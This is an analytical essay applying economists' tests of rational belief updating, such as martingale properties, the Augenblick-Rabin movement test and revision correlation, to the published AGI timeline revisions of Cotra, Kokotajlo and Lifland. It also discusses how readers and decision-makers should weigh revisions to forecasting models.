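A forecaster can have a sensible reason for every revision and still react too slowly or too strongly to new evidence. Someone who moves a date earlier five times in a row may have moved it too little each time. Economists have developed tests for this that use only the forecasts, so a reader can apply them without knowing anything about AI. But the tests need many probabilities for fixed events, and forecasters of AI have published few.

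### Why a probability should not drift

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and expects to say 40% after reading next month's news. The forecaster already believes that the news will point to an earlier arrival, and so should say 40% today. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. The proof takes one line. If A is the event and s is whatever the forecaster might learn, then

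P(A) = Σ P(s) × P(A | s)

Here P(A | s) is the probability the forecaster will hold after learning s, so the right-hand side is the expected value of that later probability. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

The rule limits the average change, so a rise and a fall need not be equally likely. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each of the next two years if it hasn't already arrived, for a total of 19%. After a year without AGI, the forecaster's probability drops to 10%. There is a 90% chance of this fall and a 10% chance of a jump to 100%, so the average is still 19%. A forecaster who keeps lowering a probability as a deadline approaches may therefore be behaving correctly. It is a mistake to expect the probability to rise or fall on average and not revise it now.

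### Why a median date can drift

The rule doesn't apply to a median, because a median is not an average. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that current methods produce AGI in 2030, and a 40% chance that they fail and AGI takes until 2060. The median is 2030. If next year's research settles which will happen, the median has a 60% chance of staying at 2030 and a 40% chance of jumping to 2060, so on average it will move 12 years later. Knowing this gives the forecaster no reason to change the median today. If the two probabilities were swapped, the median would start at 2060 and on average move 12 years earlier.

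The passing of time also moves a median. If AGI always has a 10% chance of arriving in the next year, the median is always about six and a half years away, so the median date moves a year later with every year that passes without AGI.

The mean date does follow the rule, but it is of little use here. Any chance that AGI never arrives makes the mean infinite, and even a small chance that AGI takes centuries can dominate it. In December 2025 Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050, so his mean would depend heavily on how he spread that 6%.

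To test a forecaster, a reader needs the probabilities the forecaster gave at several points in time for the same event by the same date, such as AGI by the end of 2035.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns the rule into a test. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecaster's probability, p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the probability is 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

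This follows from the rule about averages. When a probability changes from p to p′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − p′). The forecaster already knows p, so 2p − 1 is fixed. By the rule, p − p′ averages zero, and therefore the product does too.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the chance of two heads.

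| Tosses | Probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. The initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, also 3/16, and it always falls to zero.

A forecaster who changes their probabilities a lot without becoming more certain is probably overreacting to news or forgetting earlier evidence, while one who becomes very certain with little movement is probably underreacting or holding too firmly to a first opinion. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified.

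The test works on forecasts of a quantity, such as a mean arrival date, only if the reader also knows how uncertain the forecaster was. A probability that swings repeatedly between 1% and 99% is almost certainly irrational, but an expected value that swings between 0.01 and 0.99 may be reasonable if the outcome could be anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000. Similarly, a ten-year swing in a mean date is little evidence of irrationality if the forecaster thinks AGI could be centuries away.

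### Looking for revisions that follow one another

An older test measures the correlation between one revision and the next. A forecaster who takes in news gradually will tend to follow one upward revision with another, so an observer could predict the later one from the earlier. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) applied this test to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Rational revisions would have been uncorrelated, but 50 of his 51 tests showed a positive correlation. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) had already examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982 and concluded that forecasters absorbed new information slowly.

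The forecasts that Nordhaus studied moved too slowly, while the geopolitical forecasters revised theirs too much. The strength of the evidence may explain part of the difference. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Someone forecasting AI who followed this pattern would revise too much after each new AI model and too little after a thorough study.

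Each test can miss what the other detects. Augenblick and Rabin note that correlation is probably the better test when people overreact and correct themselves in the next period, whereas their own test suits steady overreaction. Their test also can't detect errors in a revision that starts from 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero and movement equals the fall in uncertainty whatever the revision is. This matters for AI forecasts because forecasters give a 50% chance of AGI by their own median date, so applying the test to that probability reveals nothing about the next revision.

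### The test applied to AI forecasts

Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% between 2020 and 2022. The movement is 0.20², or 0.04. If her revisions were unpredictable, uncertainty should on average fall by the same amount, but it rose by 0.10, from 0.1275 to 0.2275. The excess is therefore 0.04 + 0.10, or 0.14. The table gives the same calculation for the few other fixed events in these forecasters' records, taking Lifland's "more than 10%" in 2021 as 10%.

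| Forecast | Probabilities | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, transformative AI by 2036 | 15%, 35% | 0.040 | −0.100 | 0.140 |
| Cotra, transformative AI by 2050 | 50%, 60% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Greenblatt, full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 | 25%, 15%, 26% | 0.022 | −0.005 | 0.027 |
| Kokotajlo, human-level AI by 2040 | 30%, 40% | 0.010 | −0.030 | 0.040 |
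| Lifland, transformative AI by 2036 | 10%, 20% | 0.010 | −0.070 | 0.080 |

A reader can't conclude from one revision that Cotra overreacted. The equality holds on average over everything she might have learned, and a reader sees only what she did learn. Suppose that in 2020 she had a one-in-three chance of moving to 35% and a two-in-three chance of moving to 5%. The average is 15%, so she would be following the rule exactly. Moving to 35% gives an excess of 0.14 and moving to 5% gives −0.07, and the weighted average is zero.

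A rise of this size is also fairly common for a rational forecaster. If someone at 15% reaches 35%, the event should then happen 35% of the time. The chance of ever reaching 35%, multiplied by 35%, can't exceed 15%, so that chance is at most 43%. Her lower bar for transformative AI also explains part of the change.

Combining the five rows doesn't help much. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the test only when total movement is at least 3, and these five rows add up to about 0.09. It would take 75 revisions the size of Cotra's to reach 3. The rows aren't independent either, because all four forecasters were reacting to the same progress in AI. Every row began below 50% and ended closer to it, except Cotra's 2050 forecast, which started in the blind spot. The test counts movement toward 50% as excess, but forecasts also move that way when an event that seemed unlikely starts to look likely.

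### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians

The two longest published series of AGI medians are Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. Lifland compiled both series in AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts, and the group's 2026 updates extend them.

| Kokotajlo's forecast | Median for AGI | Direction | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | | Inferred from 30% by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Earlier | Inferred from 40% by 2040 |
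| November 2020 | 2030 | Earlier | Stated, for a "point of no return" |
| August 2021 and early 2022 | 2029 | Earlier | Recalled later |
| December 2022 | 2027 | Earlier | Recalled later |
| November 2023 to January 2025 | 2027 | Same | Stated, once for the automation of remote jobs |
| February and April 2025 | 2028 | Later | Stated |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | Later | Stated |
| November 2025 | Around 2030 | Later | Stated |
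| January 2026 | December 2030 | Later | Stated |
| April 2026 | About 1½ years earlier | Earlier | Stated |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Earlier | Stated for the group |
| November 2026 | Earlier again | Earlier | Stated for the group |

Lifland's series starts later, and his 2021 figure is also a recollection. He remembered roughly sharing the view of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who gave transformative AI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2060.

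| Lifland's forecast | Median for AGI | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Earlier |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Earlier |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Earlier |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Earlier |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Earlier |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Later |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Later |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | About the same |
| April 2026 | About 1½ years earlier | Earlier |
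| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Earlier |
| November 2026 | Earlier again | Earlier |

Kokotajlo and Lifland have each changed the direction of their revisions only twice. Kokotajlo moved his forecast earlier four times, later four times, and then earlier three times. Lifland moved his earlier five times, later twice, and then earlier three times.

Kokotajlo's revisions went in the same direction as the one before in 8 cases out of 10, and Lifland's in 7 out of 9. If a fair coin had chosen every direction, the chance of at least that many repeats would be about 5% for Kokotajlo and about 9% for Lifland. This pattern looks like the slow updating that Nordhaus found.

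The result is fragile, however. Without Kokotajlo's two inferred medians, the count falls to 6 out of 8, and coin flips would give a count at least that high about 14% of the time. His three moves to later dates between August 2025 and January 2026 total only about two years, part of which depends on reading "around 2030" as the middle of the year, and they could as easily count as one move. The count is then 4 out of 6, which coin flips would match or exceed about a third of the time. The two series also aren't independent, since Lifland helped persuade Kokotajlo to make his February 2025 move to a later date and the two have since shared a model. And because a median can drift for good reasons, coin flips are the wrong standard.

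Lifland's early forecasts allow a better check because he gave probabilities of arrival by 2036. He started at a little over 10% in 2021 and said about 20% in July 2022. By mid-2024 his median was 2035, so his probability for 2036 had reached about 50%. A rational forecaster who starts at 10% has at most a one-in-five chance of ever reaching 50%, so the rise is mild evidence that his 2021 figure was too low given what he could have known. At the time, he was deliberately discounting the views of people in AI safety because he thought people who expected early arrival were more likely to join the field.

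AI Futures Project gave its April 2026 update the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Revisions in both directions are evidence against the idea that the authors only ever catch up slowly with events, but overreaction would also produce them. In January 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2027. A year later it was the end of 2030, and by November 2026 he and his co-authors were giving top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. His probability for that date seems to have fallen and then risen back to near where it began, so it moved a lot while he became very little more certain. This will sometimes happen to a rational forecaster, and a single reversal can't show whether Kokotajlo was overreacting or received strong evidence in both directions.

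### An update announced in advance

On 30 December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote in AI Futures Project's announcement of its new model that he had private information pointing to somewhat earlier dates. He planned to revisit the question in "a month or three", when he would know more, and expected to move his forecast earlier then, though he couldn't say by how much. He nevertheless left his median unchanged and widened his range in both directions.

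This seems to break the rule, since he predicted his own revision and did not make it. One defence is that he was talking about a median, which can drift predictably. Another is that even a probability can be likely to rise, if the less likely fall would be larger. Suppose he gave AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2030, and there was a 70% chance that new information would raise this to 56%. Under the rule, his probability in the other 30% of cases would have to average 36%. But Kokotajlo described a modest change that he expected to go one way, and mentioned no risk of a large change in the other direction.

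The more convincing defence is that the published forecast did not yet include everything he knew. He may have needed time to work out what the information implied, or been unable to publish a number that would reveal it. He had also said that he wanted to err towards later dates out of caution, which may have offset part of the effect. In that case his beliefs could be consistent, but the published forecast was not quite the "all-things-considered" view he called it.

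Unlike most forecasters with private information, Kokotajlo told readers which way he expected his forecast to move. In April, three months later, the group moved his median date for AGI about a year and a half earlier. It attributed the change to public evidence, mainly new measurements of time horizons, so the revision doesn't show whether his private information was reliable.

### Pressure to move too little or too much

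Forecasters also have personal reasons to revise by the wrong amount. In her 2022 revision, Cotra wrote that a bigger change would make people think worse of her earlier judgement. Keeping some of her original view might therefore protect her reputation, and she suspected that she was unconsciously taking this into account.

She also described pressure in the other direction, toward earlier dates. Most of her friends and colleagues already felt that transformative AI was close, which helped justify their decision to work on AI risk, and earlier dates made her own career choices look better too. For two years people had constantly told her that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early, although she thought almost everyone outside her circle would have called them too early. She admitted that she was less curious about outsiders' objections than she should be. Cotra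 didn't know how to correct for any of this, and nobody else can tell from a single revision which pressure was stronger.

Economists have modelled forecasters who care about their reputation as well as their accuracy. In the simplest argument, good forecasters tend to make better first guesses and so have less to revise. Suppose half of all forecasters are good, and that honest revisions are large 20% of the time for good forecasters and 60% of the time for poor ones. An audience should then put the chance that a forecaster is good at 25% after a large revision and 67% after a small one. A forecaster who learns something important can therefore protect their reputation by releasing the change in several small steps, which produces the correlated revisions that Nordhaus measured. Nordhaus and Durlauf thought their data fitted forecasters who disliked looking inconsistent, and saw possible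 signs that the forecasters also drifted towards a consensus.

The same concern can make people revise too much. A newcomer with no record to protect may exaggerate a change to look well informed. Someone known for a particular date has a reason to return to it, and the AI Futures Project is known for 2027. Lifland and colleagues announced the November 2026 revision under a title ending "Will Happen in 2027 After All". They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. The METR study that prompted the revision came from outside the group, so a wish to be proved right can't be the whole explanation, but they reacted to that single study within five days.

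### Small, frequent updates and accuracy

Good forecasters revise in smaller steps, at least on short-term questions. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 with funding from a US intelligence research agency. They analysed 515 people who forecast on their own and revised their forecasts on at least ten questions each. The 481 questions were mostly about geopolitics, and half of them closed within 81 days.

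The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. A perfect score is zero, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.5. To avoid measuring updating and accuracy on the same data, they randomly split each person's questions in half, measured how the person updated on one half and their accuracy on the other, and repeated this 50 times.

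The average forecaster made two forecasts per question, and the average update was 20 percentage points. The table shows the scores the researchers' statistical model predicts for an untrained but otherwise typical forecaster.

| Habit | One standard deviation below average | Average | One standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 (score 0.39) | 1.7 (0.36) | 2.8 (0.33) |
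| Size of update, in percentage points | 10 (0.33) | 20 (0.36) | 31 (0.39) |
| Share of forecasts that repeat the last one | 1% (0.35) | 19% (0.36) | 37% (0.37) |

(The averages of 2 and 1.7 forecasts per question differ because the model uses a logarithmic scale.)

Small updates and frequent updates helped for different reasons. People who made small updates started with better forecasts and needed to change them less. People who updated often started no better than anyone else but had the most accurate final forecasts.

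This doesn't mean that a forecaster can improve by moving less. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the final forecasts as if everyone had made larger or smaller updates. Making every update 20% to 30% larger improved the scores by about 0.3%, so people had moved by nearly the right amount and, if anything, slightly too little. Augenblick and Rabin found too much movement in what seems to be the same tournament. Both findings can be true if forecasters moved back and forth before reaching a final forecast that was still slightly too cautious.

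Some evidence suggests that training changes these habits. The organisers randomly chose about half the participants to receive an hour of training in base rates, combining sources and updating. In Scientific American, the researchers reported that trained forecasters made smaller, more frequent updates and were more accurate. But the training also taught other skills, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of smaller updates.

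Atanasov and colleagues suggest using these updating patterns to identify good forecasters when questions, such as those about disruptive technologies, won't resolve for a long time. AGI forecasts fit that description, but the researchers tested the idea only on questions that had resolved. Their forecasters could see their scores throughout each season and attempted an average of 113 questions, so their updating patterns had time to become apparent. Someone who forecasts AGI has had one main question and no final score. The patterns also predicted much less once the researchers took past accuracy into account. They are mainly useful as a substitute for a track record, and nobody has shown that they work as one over decades.

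It is also unclear what counts as a small or frequent update over such a long period. Cotra made two forecasts for 2036, with one update of 20 points between them. The average tournament forecaster did almost exactly the same on a question. But her two years covered only an eighth of the time from 2020 to 2036, equivalent to the first ten days of an 81-day question.

Short-term forecasts are easier to judge. In her January 2026 forecast for time horizons, Cotra gave a 20% chance of a result above about 40 hours. The forecast soon looked too low to her. But even a well-calibrated forecaster should see results above her 80th percentile one time in five, so a single miss is weak evidence about her calibration. A few dozen such forecasts, each settled within a year, would be much better evidence of how well she updates than her median for AGI.

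## How far a reader should move when a model is revised

When a model's predicted date moves by five years, a reader should rarely move their own estimate that far. How far to move depends on why the authors changed the date and what the reader had already taken into account.

### What each cause should do to an estimate

A reader should count each piece of evidence only once. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, partly because of METR's new test suite and the latest models' results on it. Both were already public, so a reader who had moved their estimate when METR released them had no reason to move it again for them in April. Cotra, Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project all reacted to much the same new models in early 2026, so their reactions together are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. A reader can still learn from those reactions if the forecasters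 understand better than the reader what the results imply.

When a revision fixes a mistake, the reader should remove the mistake's whole effect from the part of their estimate that came from the model, because the mistake never gave the old date any real support. For AI 2027's interpolation bug, that effect was nine months.

A repair is also evidence about mistakes nobody has found yet. Suppose Ana finds six mistakes in a model, and Ben, working separately, finds four, two of which Ana also found. Ben caught a third of Ana's six. If he caught a third of all the mistakes, there are 12, and four are still undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both checkers will have found the obvious mistakes.

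Undiscovered mistakes are mainly a reason to be less certain. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead thought the AI Futures Project's model was too confident in giving the automated coder (AC) a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead lowered these to 60% and 80%. A reader needs a further reason to move the date itself, such as a belief that modellers are more likely to overlook obstacles to progress than things that would speed it up.

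When authors change a model's structure, readers should ask whether they would have accepted the new assumption before knowing which way it moved the date. Counting computing power for experiments made AI 2027's date about a year later. A reader who had always thought that experiments limit research had probably allowed for this already, but a reader newly persuaded by the argument should add the full year to the part of their estimate that rests on the model.

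A reader shouldn't move their own forecast just because a model's authors changed the milestone. If the authors start forecasting an easier event, the reader should convert the new date into one for the old event before comparing it with the old date. The same applies if the authors change a condition, such as assuming that nobody slows AI down. Cotra's lower bar for transformative AI (TAI) in 2022 is a partial exception, because a reader who finds her argument for it convincing has a reason to move.

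A change in the author's judgement deserves only as much weight as the reader gives that author's opinion, and less if the author is following other people. Lifland said he moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035 partly because he had spent time around people who expected transformative AI sooner. A reader who already knew what those people thought would learn almost nothing from that part of the move.

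### A reader who gives the model 40% weight

Between April and December 2025, the AI Futures Project's date for the superhuman coder (SC) moved from about the start of 2027 to about the start of 2032, with every input at its median. Suppose a reader bases 40% of their own estimate on this date and 60% on other grounds, which point to 2040:

- Before: 0.4 × 2027 + 0.6 × 2040 = 2034.8
- After: 0.4 × 2032 + 0.6 × 2040 = 2036.8

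The estimate moves by two years, which is 40% of five, if the reader had taken the old date at face value. The table shows what happens if they had not.

| What the reader had done before the revision | Model's date as the reader counted it, before | After | Shift in the reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken the model at face value | 2027 | 2032 | 2 years |
| Added 1.5 years for unknown errors, and now adds nothing | 2028.5 | 2032 | 1.4 years |
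| Added 1.5 years for unknown errors, and still does | 2028.5 | 2033.5 | 2 years |
| Already counted the slower growth in time horizons | 2027.6 | 2032 | about 1.8 years |

The year and a half equals the allowance Lifland made for errors in April 2025. A reader who now adds nothing is assuming that the authors have found all of those errors. If the reader thinks the new model is better tested but still imperfect, and keeps half of the allowance, the shift would be 1.7 years.

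Whether a reader has already counted the evidence makes little difference here, because the authors attributed only 0.6 of the five years to slower growth in time horizons. It would have mattered much more in April 2026, when new data accounted for roughly three quarters of an 18-month move in the other direction. A reader with the same 40% weight would have moved by about seven months if the data were new to them, and about two months if they had already counted the data.

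This applies only if the reader adjusted the whole estimate when the evidence came out. If they adjusted only the 60% that rests on other grounds, they still have to adjust the part that rests on the model when the model is revised. That doesn't count the evidence twice, because they adjust each part for it only once.

Averaging dates is also a shortcut that can mislead, and averaging probabilities is better. Suppose nearly all the model's probability falls before the reader's median, both before and after the revision. The model still contributes about 40 percentage points by that date, so the reader's median barely moves. The chance of arrival in the next few years may still change a lot. Corrections to one version of AI 2027's model cut its chance of an SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. If the reader's other grounds gave 10%, their overall chance would fall from 28% to 18%.

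A weight of 40% is high for a single model. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates. His own 80% range for TAI runs from three years to 100 years, with a median of 2038. He suggests that combining the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, would be a reasonable approach. With equal weights, a five-year revision by one of the three would move the average date by 20 months. The average might move less if another of them revised in the opposite direction. Since 2023, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's earlier.

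### Whether to act on a flawed model

These calculations assume the model deserves some weight. titotal, who found many of the faults in AI 2027's model, objected to people basing life decisions on it at all. As a physicist, titotal expects a model to have strong theoretical support or to have passed tests against existing data before anyone acts on it.

The case for giving such models no weight is that they mostly reflect what their authors already believe. The same version of AI 2027's model gave a date at least three years later with FutureSearch's inputs than with Lifland's. One reader of the critique argued that if a curve is very sensitive to its inputs, and the authors choose the inputs that feel right, they might as well draw the curve by hand. That reader still gave some weight to the authors' intuitions, but as well-informed opinions rather than the extension of a measured trend.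 Lifland replied that he had tried not to choose inputs to fit his beliefs but had probably done so to some extent.

But building the model also changed its authors' minds, so it was not purely a record of what they already believed. The work helped move Kokotajlo's median later, from 2027 to 2028. Lifland told AXRP that his median for AGI had been in the mid-2030s a year before publication and moved earlier, to about 2031, after METR's trend appeared and he had worked on the forecast.

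A reader who rejects the model still has to decide what to believe instead. Cotra's report also relied heavily on judgement, and its date now looks too late. Anyone who ignores both models and carries on as before is relying on a guess about when transformative AI will arrive, usually that it won't be soon. Nobody has checked that guess, and it can also be wrong in either direction.

Lifland defends publishing a flawed model on the grounds that an explicit calculation lets other people find its mistakes and build something better. AI 2027 supports him, since outsiders found mistakes in it and the authors fixed them. This process can correct errors in either direction, but only if somebody does the work. Lifland told AXRP that, given how much attention AI 2027 received, he was disappointed by how little good work had built on it. Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress stood for years even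 though she had told readers it was her least researched input.

An explicit model can also do harm before anyone corrects it. The commenter who cited the flawed paper on government debt also mentioned the economist Paul Samuelson, who predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. The example shows that being correctable is not enough, though it doesn't show that informal guesses about the Soviet economy were any better. Readers benefit from corrections only if they keep up with them. Someone who made plans from AI 2027's April 2025 dates and never checked for revisions was still relying on the model's uncorrected mistakes.

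Scott Alexander takes a position between these two. In his review of Cotra's report for Astral Codex Ten, he recommends treating forecasts "as small updates useful for resolving near-total uncertainty into merely partial uncertainty". He also warns against what he calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, in which people decide that because a forecast might be wrong, they can keep assuming nothing unusual will happen.

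Doubting a model can make early arrival more likely. Suppose a model has twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute to cover, at one order of magnitude a year, so AI arrives in 12 years. If the true rate is half as fast, AI takes 24 years, and if it is twice as fast, AI takes six. A reader who thinks all three rates are equally likely should give AI a one-in-three chance of arriving within ten years, compared with no chance if the model is taken literally.

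Doubt instead lowers the chance of arrival by a given date when the model puts that chance above 50%, which is why Halstead's doubts made an AC by 2030 less likely. The calculation also shows that an error of the same size can delay the date more than it brings it forward, since the slower rate adds 12 years and the faster one removes six.

Alexander's advice to make small updates is sound for most revisions, but how small depends on how much the reader already knows. Someone who has never thought about when transformative AI might arrive has little to weigh a forecast against, so the first careful model they read should change their view a lot. The authors' fifth revision should usually change a regular reader's view much less. A reader who makes every update small out of habit will lag behind the evidence, as Nordhaus's economic forecasters did.

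### When a revision changes a decision

A revision changes a decision only if it moves the reader's probability across the point where a different choice becomes better. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking if the probability of the loss is more than C ÷ L.

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord compares governments to a town near a volcano. Experts disagree about whether the volcano will erupt within a year or in ten years or more, and the town can't just choose the estimate it prefers. It needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should also start the slower work of building earthworks to divert the lava.

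Suppose the evacuation plan costs €1 million and would prevent €50 million of harm, while the earthworks cost €15 million and would prevent €100 million. The plan is worth its cost if the chance of an eruption is above 2%, and the earthworks are if it is above 15%. If the experts lower their estimate from 20% to 10%, the town should still make the plan but shouldn't start the earthworks.

Cotra's 2022 revision made little difference to plans for a similar reason. Her earlier estimate of 15% by 2036 already roughly met Open Philanthropy's test of a probability in the tens of percent within 10 to 20 years, and her new estimate of 35% met it more comfortably. Limited capacity to find and assess grants, rather than a lack of money, was the main constraint on the organisation's spending on AI risk. Cotra had also already chosen a career direction that looked at least as good if transformative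 AI came earlier.

The largest strategic change Cotra was considering in 2022 concerned the order of events. She thought that fairly limited AI might allow very fast progress on making AI safe in the months or year before more dangerous AI arrived. That possibility would matter whether this happened in 2035 or 2045. When a commenter suggested that disagreements about dates rarely decide much among people already worried about AI, Cotra agreed that the more detailed disagreements revealed by those disputes are usually more valuable. But she still saw value in showing outsiders that transformative AI could come soon.

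Many people argue for acting on early dates even if those dates are unlikely, because preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early. One reply to titotal argued that if people prepare for early AI and it doesn't come, they may lose credibility and some may damage their careers, but if it comes and nobody has prepared, society could face mass unemployment or new weapons without any defences. In the formula's terms, L is so much larger than C that even a low probability justifies acting. Most revisions therefore won't change the decision, because the probability stays above the threshold.

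The argument is strongest for precautions that require little sacrifice and are easy to reverse. The same reply defended people who had saved less or put off having children because of AI 2027, on the grounds that a few years of either would do no lasting damage if AI came late. That is reasonable for modest changes in saving but less convincing for having children, because some people who wait a few years will no longer be able to have them.

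Acting too early also has downsides that are easy to overlook. In Forethought's essay, Ord expects some people to dismiss warnings about AI if 2027 passes without AGI, because many readers took that year as a firm prediction. He also worries that people who expect AI soon will compromise their principles to win over whoever is in power now. He thinks governments still prepare too little for early arrival, but that people already working on AI risk may have gone from hedging against it to betting on it.

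Ord writes books even though each takes about five years to plan, publish and have an effect, and he gives TAI about a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time. A book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If a revision raised the chance to 35%, the book would keep 65%. That should change his plans only if a quicker project, certain to finish in time, was worth between 65% and 80% of the book's full value. Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than their next best. He guesses that an option that takes five to ten years to produce results will remain a person's best about half the time after they allow for the chance that TAI arrives first.

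Some choices are much closer. The newsletter Multiplier considers someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective, but only until the end of 2036. If TAI arrives at the end of 2033, the two choices tie, because seven years of work without the degree equals five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness. Any revision to that date, however small, would then break the tie.

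Multiplier argues against planning around a single date, because the important decisions about AI will be spread over many years, some of them after TAI arrives. On rough figures that Greenblatt endorsed, 15% of their importance falls before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036 and 40% later. Someone who studies for a degree until 2029 misses the first 15 points. The degree then increases their effect on the next 45 points by 40%, a gain of 18 points, so taking the degree is slightly better.

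The newsletter's author then allows for how much difference one person can make. Fewer people work on AI risk now than probably will later, and the companies and officials who matter are easier to identify now, so the author counts work before 2029 as three times as valuable as work from 2029 to 2036. With this weighting, missing those two years loses 45 points instead of 15, and the degree is clearly the worse choice.

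On these figures, a revision would have to move about eight of the 15 points from before 2029 to the following eight years to make the degree worthwhile again. But the multiplier of three matters more than the dates, because the degree is the better choice whenever the multiplier is below 1.2. The author adapted the multiplier from a survey about a slightly different question and says it may be totally wrong. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of each arrival date from the value of acting in that case, and disputes that early dates obviously offer more influence. Someone deciding whether to take the degree should therefore examine the multiplier before worrying about the next revision to a model's date.
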